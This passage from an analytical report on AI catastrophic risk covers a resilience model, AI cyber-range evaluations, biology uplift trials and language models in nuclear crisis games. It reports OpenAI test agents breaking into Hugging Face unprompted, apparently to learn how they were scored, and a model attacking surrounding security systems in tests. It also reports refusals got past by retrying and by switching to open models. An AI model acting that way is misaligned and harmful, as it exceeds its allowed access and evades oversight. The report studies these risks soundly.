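where e is about 2.718. The yearly risk is 0.09% when R is 7, 0.7% when R is 5 and 5% when R is 3. Each lost unit of resilience multiplies the risk by about 2.7, so the same loss is much more dangerous for a society that is already weak. Falling from 7 to 5 adds about 0.6 percentage points to the yearly risk, and falling from 5 to 3 adds 4.3. The shocks themselves are no different. AI could also raise the risk by making shocks larger. If R stays at 7 and the average shock grows by 40%, the yearly risk is the same as if R had fallen to 5.

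Resilience changes every year:

next year's R = this year's R + adaptation − erosion

Adaptation includes better defences, new laws and spare capacity. Erosion includes lost trust, weakened institutions and dependence on fragile software. The table shows the cumulative risk over 40 years, starting with R at 7 and using the formula for a hazard that varies over time.

| Adaptation minus erosion, per year | R after 40 years | Yearly risk by then | Total risk over 40 years |
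|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 11 | 0.002% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 7 | 0.09% | 3.6% |
| −0.1 | 3 | 5% | 38% |

The argument over accumulation is therefore about whether adaptation or erosion is larger. In the model, a difference of a tenth of a unit a year changes the total risk from about 1% to 38%.

The model so far has no threshold. It has one only if erosion speeds up as society weakens. Suppose adaptation is steady at 0.2 a year and erosion is 1/R, so they balance when R is 5. A society at 5.5 slowly recovers, while one at 4.5 declines faster and faster. A shock too small to cause a collapse could still push society from 5.5 to 4.5 and turn recovery into decline, which is close to Kasirzadeh's fourth stage. Suppose instead that erosion is steady at 0.2 and adaptation is 1/R, because people respond more strongly as conditions get worse. The balance is still at 5, but society returns to it from either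 side, and the yearly risk settles at 0.7%.

The effect of losing resilience also depends on the distribution of shock sizes. If very large shocks are less rare than the exponential curve implies, as may be true of wars and pandemics, resilience protects society less, and losing it raises the risk by a smaller factor. With a yearly risk of 1/R², for example, a fall in R from 7 to 3 raises the risk about fivefold, from 2% to 11%. On the exponential curve, the same fall raises it about 55-fold.

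### Whether people would push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual catastrophe contain only feedback that makes the risks worse. In the model's terms, they leave out adaptation that grows with the danger. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and protesters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Resistance to AI already includes the Writers Guild of America's 2023 strike over its use and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data.

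People can also react to AI before its effects arrive. A sound bank may fail if enough customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of overwhelmingly powerful AI could cause a social upheaval that changes or stops its development. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". He also doubts that decline would be uniform across the world. The European Union's worker protections and social insurance may help it absorb job losses, and the Chinese government controls deployment more tightly than the American government.

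Kasirzadeh does include some resistance in her scenario. Citizens oppose surveillance and riot during the blackouts, and she allows for temporary recoveries. But resistance only makes things worse, because governments respond with more surveillance and the riots add to the chaos. A universal basic income might have softened the job losses, but corporations resist the taxes needed to fund it. Nobody wins a lasting reform, and Jedlička is right that this is a large assumption for a scenario that covers more than a decade of upheaval.

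However, resistance does not necessarily make society more resilient. A strike that wins money for retraining adds to adaptation, but a civil conflict over automation adds to erosion and may be a large shock in itself. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI companies, and radicals who oppose the technology. He acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact, and that authorities may suppress an uprising and entrench the existing order. Decline could also continue for a long time before anyone revolts. His argument is a good reason to doubt that society would decline smoothly into collapse, but it doesn't show that the total risk is lower.

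### Whether a collapse would be permanent

Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as restricting the term "existential catastrophe" to a single decisive event, which excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Under this definition, a slow accumulation of harms can't be an existential catastrophe, but the objection is mostly about labels. In the 2040 scenario, recovery must become impossible at some point after the blackouts. Ord could call that point the catastrophe and everything before it a set of risk factors. His definition would rule out only a decline in which no such point could be identified, even in hindsight.

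The distinction still affects where governments put their effort. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation arrangements. For accumulative risk, she proposes many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She recommends combining the two approaches.

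A more serious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any earlier one, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as happened with Covid-19. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would last. The pandemic disrupted almost every economy at about the same time, and most recovered within a few years.

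Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that permanence needs evidence of its own. Severe disruption is not yet a collapse, and a collapse may last for centuries without being irreversible. Nor do survivors have to rebuild today's institutions, as long as they regain the capacities that a viable human future requires. They express the gap as a formula:

existential risk through a catastrophe = p × (1 − Q)

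Let p be the chance that AI contributes to a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q the chance that humanity, after such a catastrophe, avoids extinction, permanent collapse and a permanent loss of influence over its future. If p were 38%, as in the worst row of the table, the existential risk would be about 0.4% with a Q of 99% and 3.8% with a Q of 90%. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for existential outcomes without such a catastrophe, including gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence as AI replaces their participation.

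There is little evidence about Q. Grey and Segerie (2025) consider an irrecoverable collapse possible but extremely unlikely, in a footnote to *The AI Risk Spectrum* that relies on a 2020 analysis by Rodriguez. Settlement patterns support their view. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so some groups would probably survive even a worldwide collapse and be able to rebuild.

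The best reply for the accumulative hypothesis is that the risk of collapse and the chance of recovery are connected. The institutions that prevent a collapse also organise the recovery, so a society weak enough to collapse has probably lost some of its ability to rebuild. Recoveries from earlier collapses may therefore be a poor guide. This argument is strongest if the erosion reaches every region, and Jedlička's point about differences between countries counts against that. Kasirzadeh's scenario probably needs the wars at its end to make the collapse permanent, because people can repair a power grid and, more slowly, restore trust. Accumulation is therefore a more plausible route to global catastrophe than to existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker version, which she calls accumulative catastrophic risk.

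### What would count as evidence

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses the distinction to criticise a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. In their model, powerful AI will destroy humanity unless at least one of four things happens: AI never becomes capable enough, society bans the dangerous research, the systems' goals turn out to be harmless, or safety measures work perfectly. Vredenburgh objects that a technical limit on AI would leave accumulative risk in place, because that risk comes from the widespread use of connected systems without adequate safeguards. If she is right, the world could become steadily more fragile even if AI stalls for decades before becoming transformative.

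She also doubts that society would get a useful warning. A serious accident might persuade governments to ban a technology, but an accumulating danger may not cause one until late in the process. Her example is the 2008 financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure was alarming enough to bring stricter rules. The system coped with shocks until reserves fell too low.

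In the resilience model, too, 20 years without a collapse would be almost no evidence about whether society was becoming weaker. If R falls from 7 to 5 over those 20 years, the chance of no collapse is about 95%, compared with 98% if R stays at 7.

Vredenburgh sees a related problem with the precautionary principle, the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. One more AI system adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so the rule may support approving it, but it may support caution when applied to all such systems together. Regulators who judge systems one at a time could therefore approve every one and end up with a fragile society.

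Regulators learned from the financial crisis to measure resilience directly, for example through stress tests, in which a central bank simulates a sudden shock and checks whether banks would still meet their capital and liquidity requirements. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar measures of how vulnerable social systems are to AI. Her example also shows adaptation, since the crisis led to better monitoring and the banking system survived. It therefore illustrates accumulating fragility much better than permanent collapse.

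Outside banking, the clearest evidence that harms are accumulating would be that shocks of similar size do more damage, or take longer to recover from, as AI use spreads. Recovery time is especially useful because systems close to a tipping point often recover more slowly from small disturbances, which could give warning before a collapse. Distrust and polarisation have many causes besides AI, so the effect should also be larger where people use AI more heavily. If the harms reinforce one another, as the hypothesis predicts, a cyberattack should cause more disorder in countries where AI-generated disinformation has already damaged trust. Faster recoveries in the countries that adopt AI earliest would count against the hypothesis.

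Kasirzadeh acknowledges that nobody yet has the thresholds, models or warning signals that such monitoring would need. She proposes building computer simulations and checking them against historical data. A simulation that contains only reinforcing feedback will tend to produce a collapse regardless of the facts, so its builders would first have to use past shocks to estimate how strongly people adapt.

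## Cyberattack and biological tools

Besides wearing down resilience, AI could make cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics more likely, both for much the same reason. Some people want to do great harm, but few of them have the skill, time and money for a large attack. A tool that supplies some of the missing skill, or does weeks of work overnight, lets more of them try. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with an AI tool than without it.

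The danger also depends on who can get the tool. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. It loses these options if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone can then download them, remove the safeguards and run the model in private, and the company can't take the copies back.

### How far open models lag behind

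The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pairs open models with closed ones that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases. Open models released from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. By June 2026 the gap had shrunk to 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month, matched the best closed models from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. A long run cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus models. Safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

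In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models at turning known browser flaws into working attacks. This is compatible with open models trailing closed ones by 4 to 7 months, because AISI estimated that gap by matching open models with closed ones released before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had measured, and AISI does not claim that open models will repeat them on the same schedule. If they did, an open model with the cyber skills of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027.

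Open models let users keep their data private and adapt the model, and some kinds of safety research need access to the weights. But publishing a dangerous model creates a continuing state risk, and how fast that risk fades depends on how quickly people can fix the weaknesses the model exploits.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI measures cyber skill partly with short, self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in one program. It times human experts on over a third of the tasks and estimates how long the rest would take them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses these times to calculate an 80% time horizon for cyber tasks, similar to METR's for software. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised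 this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, and only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so the test can no longer measure how good they are.

An attack on a whole network requires many such steps in the right order. AISI built a simulation called "The Last Ones", in which a model starts with access to a company's network and must take it over completely. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates an expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete success, in April 2026. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", covers operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on both simulations.

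| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 (16 steps on average) |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
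| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

Neither of the older networks had defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December 2026, was meant to be much harder. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it had stronger security controls, and its builders had not planted a route in. The models received only a goal and devised new techniques along the way. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that the models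 solved it the first time AISI used it.

At that price, the cost of running the model would deter very few criminals. But the simulated network was easier to break into than its builders intended. A fault in its router let the models fake connections from inside, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and no human or AI security team was responding to the attack. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Many organisations would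 therefore probably be easier to break into if nobody was monitoring their networks.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold and the Hugging Face breach

In September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" cyber level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

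- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer behind it. The victim only had to open a file. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

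OpenAI judged its own model by its own rules, but the Zero Energy result broadly supports its view of the second condition. Evidence on the first condition is less complete. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside test on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, at least double GPT-5.6 Sol's rate at each level. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are probably rough.

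A breach in July 2026 had already shown that AI can cause harm without a human attacker. While taking a cyber test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They were apparently trying to find out how the test was scored. In the terms used earlier, this was an accident, and banning malicious users would not have prevented it.

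OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the breach. It later built tests that give a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems when its assigned task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the product safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests that simulated the original setting, while Astra never did. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a model may behave differently outside its developer's tests.

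### Attacks with a tool that its author withdrew

Criminals and governments can benefit from AI without the strongest models. In July 2026 a user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX, free software that uses AI agents to plan and carry out a cyberattack after the operator sets a goal. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* reports that its developer later shut the project down, but thousands of copies were already circulating. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that researchers had counted more than 130 variants by late November. ARTEX relies on a separate language model. The developer of a closed model can refuse the requests that ARTEX sends, but an attacker can connect it to an open model instead.

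Microsoft found Chinese and North Korean state groups using the ARTEX AI framework. In one campaign, a group aligned with the Chinese state tried passwords on Microsoft 365 accounts, failing more than 151,000 times and peaking at 2,900 attempts a minute. The group went from choosing targets to holding privileged access in under three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

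None of the techniques were new. ARTEX saved the attackers time and labour, which helps skilled groups attack more targets and, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, lets poorly funded criminals carry out complex attacks. The speed also makes the attacks easier to notice, because by default ARTEX does not try to hide what it does. The NCSC expects defenders to lose some of this advantage once developers design such tools to avoid detection.

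Attackers also reportedly used ARTEX against the European Commission in a campaign first detected on 22 October, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). The Commission shut down several applications and had restored most of them by 19 November. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that AI tools also helped attackers disrupt the UK's welfare and pensions department. It also reports that Canada discovered a breach of its export-permit system on 25 November and restored the system three days later. Canada did not link its case to the others.

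### Whether a cyberattack could cause a global catastrophe

These attacks disrupted government services for days or weeks. To kill a tenth of humanity, the LEAP panel's threshold, a cyberattack would probably have to cut off power, water, food or medicine in many countries for months. One attack could most plausibly reach that many places through shared software, because a flaw in a widely used product exposes all its users. Attackers can also corrupt a supplier's software to reach its customers, and the group in the password campaign had also used ARTEX for a supply-chain attack of this kind. The Cooling Tower results suggest that AI is becoming able to attack physical machinery, at least where nobody is defending it.

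Lasting damage is harder to cause because operators can reinstall software, run some equipment by hand and disconnect the most important machines. An outage would last for months only if equipment were destroyed or new attacks came faster than people could repair the damage. Few attackers would want this, since spies need the networks they are watching to keep working and criminals need victims who can pay. But an attack could spread further than intended, and agents like those at OpenAI might not consider such consequences at all. An attack on a nuclear-armed state's warning or command systems could do far more harm by starting a war.

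Cyberattacks are therefore more plausible as a cause of smaller disasters, which the LEAP panelists also expected, and as a threat to resilience. A country recovering from a pandemic or a war would suffer much more from an attack on its hospitals and payment systems than it would in a calm year.

Defenders also benefit from these tools, because a software's owner can use them to find flaws and repair the code for every user. While testing Astra, OpenAI found two previously unknown flaws, which it was reporting to the software's maintainers. It gave Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work later. Open models take months to catch up with the best closed models, which gives defenders time to fix the flaws that the closed models can find. However, OpenAI admits that its safeguards may also stop legitimate security work.

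Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends on how fast defenders fix flaws in their systems. The NCSC wants organisations to deal with flaws in hours, and to disconnect old systems that they can't monitor or update. A large software company may manage that, but a small hospital with old equipment may not. AI could therefore make the best-protected organisations safer while leaving others more exposed, including many that society needs in an emergency.

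### What the laboratory trial found

In biology, there is much stronger evidence about how well models answer questions than about what users can do with the answers. Models now beat PhD-level experts by up to 60% on some open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But a written test does not measure the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires, or whether a beginner can get useful advice from a model.

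*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Active Site gave them either language models or only the internet, and they worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core workflow, which was the main measure, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many novices into competent virologists, but so few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a modest uplift.

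Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed one task using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Part of the task was done entirely on a computer, where AI should have helped most. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones, but many had asked for several sets and then used the wrong one. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

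The reanalysis puts the success rate at the hands-on step at 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. Wrong advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway, so the 41% is an upper estimate. A new trial with 2026 models would be stronger evidence than better advice in a reanalysis.

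### The sceptics' case

Brendan Walker-Munro, a security researcher at Southern Cross University in Australia, distinguishes having a recipe for a biological weapon from being able to make one. Laboratory work needs training as well as equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*. Lack of information was only one obstacle, so removing it may leave most would-be attackers as incapable as before. Walker-Munro still sees a danger, because he thinks AI is also making lack of expertise less of a barrier.

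Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* reports that Filippa Lentzos of King's College London considers AI an amplifier of existing expertise. On this view, the more immediate risk comes from organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff. Five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 fit that description. Scientists outside the United States had tried to use its model, Claude, for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins, and some had found ways around blocked requests. Anthropic banned the accounts. The scientists' intentions are unclear, because legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics.

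Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project of its own. Cases involving human plotters are hard to interpret. Indian police investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others used chatbots to look up a toxin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) objects to treating a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only by practice, as a defence against misuse. It argues that some misuse would require only basic laboratory skills, which are not especially rare, and that biosecurity professionals may be relying too much on this barrier. The barrier could also weaken as laboratories automate more of their work. The sceptics' argument is strongest for a complete novice working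 alone, which is the case the trial covered. It is weaker for someone with a science degree who lacks one specialist skill, and the trial did not measure how much AI would help that person.

### Forecasting an epidemic with and without AI

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute estimated the size of this effect by asking 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). Participants gave the probability for 2028, then revised it on the assumption that AI had reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert's estimate was 0.3% a year at baseline and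 1.5% if AI had those abilities.

Both forecasts are for the same event, so the difference between them is a direct estimate of AI's effect as a risk factor. The experts expect AI to make such an epidemic five times as likely, though AI does not cause one by itself. If the two hazard rates held for 12 years, the wait until Ord's median date, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3.5% at the lower rate and 17% at the higher one.

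According to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh reposted, most participants did not expect AI to beat humans on the virology test until after 2030, but a separate study showed that it already had. Experts who stood by their conditional forecasts should therefore have moved their current estimates most of the way towards 1.5%. But people who misjudge how soon AI will pass a test may also misjudge how much passing it matters. The laboratory trial is a reason to think they overestimated the effect, because strong test results did not produce much practical help in 2025. The forecasting study also identified safeguards that would reduce the risk.

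A separate model gives a similar answer for lone attackers. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to turn a test result into a probability. Its scenario assumes that AI enables another 10% of people with science degrees to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Most of this increase comes from the first assumption, and no trial has yet shown an uplift of that size.

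### From an epidemic to a global catastrophe

Dividing those 12,000 deaths by the rise in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The LEAP panel's threshold for a catastrophe is several hundred times higher than that average and about 8,000 times higher than the institute's threshold of 100,000 deaths. Neither estimate can therefore be used as the yearly hazard of a global catastrophe.

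*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen and a 0.01% chance of extinction from one. The median biorisk expert gave 3% and 1%. Taken at face value, the experts thought about one in three such catastrophes would end in extinction, while the superforecasters thought about one in 80 would. This gap leaves the existential part of the risk very uncertain.

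AI may also affect small and large epidemics differently. Novices with chatbots would most likely try to use existing pathogens, whereas designing a new one that resists treatment would take highly trained teams. Helping novices would then mainly increase the number of smaller outbreaks, while the risk of a global catastrophe would depend more on how much AI helps experts and states. The 1.5% forecast does not divide the extra risk between these groups.

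AI also helps defenders by speeding up vaccine research and the detection of outbreaks. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that in autumn 2026 the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, both to develop medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon. But biological defences take longer to spread than software repairs. A company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, which makes old hacking tools much less useful. Even a vaccine designed in a day would need testing, manufacture and delivery to billions of people. Information from an open model about a pathogen could therefore stay dangerous for much longer than information about a software flaw.

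## Military AI, arms races and nuclear war

A cyberattack on warning or command systems is one way AI could push nuclear-armed states towards war. Another is by weakening mutually assured destruction, the expectation that whoever strikes first will suffer a devastating reply. Peace between these states has rested largely on that expectation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes several ways AI could weaken it. Armed forces already have some of the necessary technology, but no state has demonstrated the rest.

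### Faster decisions, better detection and cheaper fighting

AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a leader may have only minutes to judge whether a warning is real. If one side's software finds targets faster, the other side feels pressure to react faster too. The US military's Project Maven already searches drone footage and can pick out possible targets by itself (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*). Shorter deadlines leave less time to check an alarm or telephone the other side. But faster analysis could also leave more of those minutes for thinking, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI might make military decisions more reliable. The effect depends on whether governments use the speed to act sooner or to check more.

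Better detection threatens deterrence more directly. If AI could track submarines and mobile missiles, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example, a disarming first strike might become possible. But such a strike has to destroy nearly everything. If a country has 50 mobile missiles and each independently has a 95% chance of being hit, the chance that none survives is 0.95^50, or about 8%. At 99% per missile, it is about 61%. In practice the hits would not be independent, since a decoy that fools the software once may fool it every time.

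No state has publicly shown that it can track a rival's whole force this well. But a state that only fears its weapons are exposed may still keep them ready to launch at short notice, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

Autonomous weapons could lead governments to accept clashes they would otherwise avoid, because they would be risking machines instead of their own soldiers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that swarms of small drones could do great damage without clearly crossing a line that would justify a nuclear response. The victim might eventually threaten major force to stop the attacks. Self-steering drones exist, but no one has shown that swarms could quickly disable nuclear weapons or the command systems that control them.

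### AI advice near nuclear command

Automating a nuclear launch does not require modern AI. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic retaliation system, Perimeter, during the Cold War. Such systems can appeal to governments because a threat looks more credible if nobody can back down at the last moment. They are dangerous because they remove a human check. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false.

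Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to keep any decision on nuclear use under human control, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed the principle. Outsiders can't inspect the command systems to check whether states follow these stated policies.

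The commitments also allow a human to make the final decision on the basis of a warning and a list of options that AI produced. In July 2023 the US Defense Department was testing five language models as planners in a simulated conflict. Rivera and colleagues expect militaries to use such models as advisers before letting them act alone, but warn that officers may come to follow the advice with little thought. An enemy might also tamper with the data that an AI system receives. Governments mostly keep secret how much modern AI they have already put into early warning.

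### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have tested what such advice might look like by having language models play national leaders. Rivera and colleagues ran ten games with each of five models from 2023 in each of three scenarios. In a game, eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a full nuclear attack.

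All five models built up their armed forces and escalated early, even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1% to 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may learn to escalate from scholarship that concentrates on how wars grow, though they did not test this.

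Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied newer models in a game about nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

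In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

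The game's rules partly explain this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that held back would tend to lose. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. Payne's result is better evidence that models will use nuclear weapons when a game rewards it than that they would recommend using them in a real crisis.

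The comparison between games with and without a deadline is more informative. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 won no games and rarely used nuclear weapons. With one, it won 75% of its games and used nuclear weapons in every game. Testing a model only in calm conditions could therefore give a false impression of how it behaves under pressure. Payne notes that 21 games is a small sample, and developers have since replaced all three models.

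Jensen and colleagues instead gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and asked each to choose one of a few options, with no game to win. In crisis or conflict scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

This contradicts Payne's 95% less than it seems to. His games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, just under half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and how each side reacts to the other.

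The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times in the same words, and the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. For 24%, they mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers. They chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Jensen and colleagues also report that some models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

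These experiments can show what a model tends to recommend and how easily the wording changes its answer, which an army needs to know if it plans to use one as an adviser. They can't show how likely a government is to start a nuclear war, because real leaders consult other people, fear for their own lives and can ignore the software. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers to the same scenarios. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. A more useful experiment would have officials play the same crisis with and without AI advice.

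### Why rivals trade safety for speed

The race to develop AI could also make war more likely. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the standard model of such a race in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Several teams compete to build a transformative system. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

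If there is no disaster, the winning team gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by d, and it chooses safety level s. The team in second place can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. Overtaking pays if s is greater than d/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most

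s = d / e

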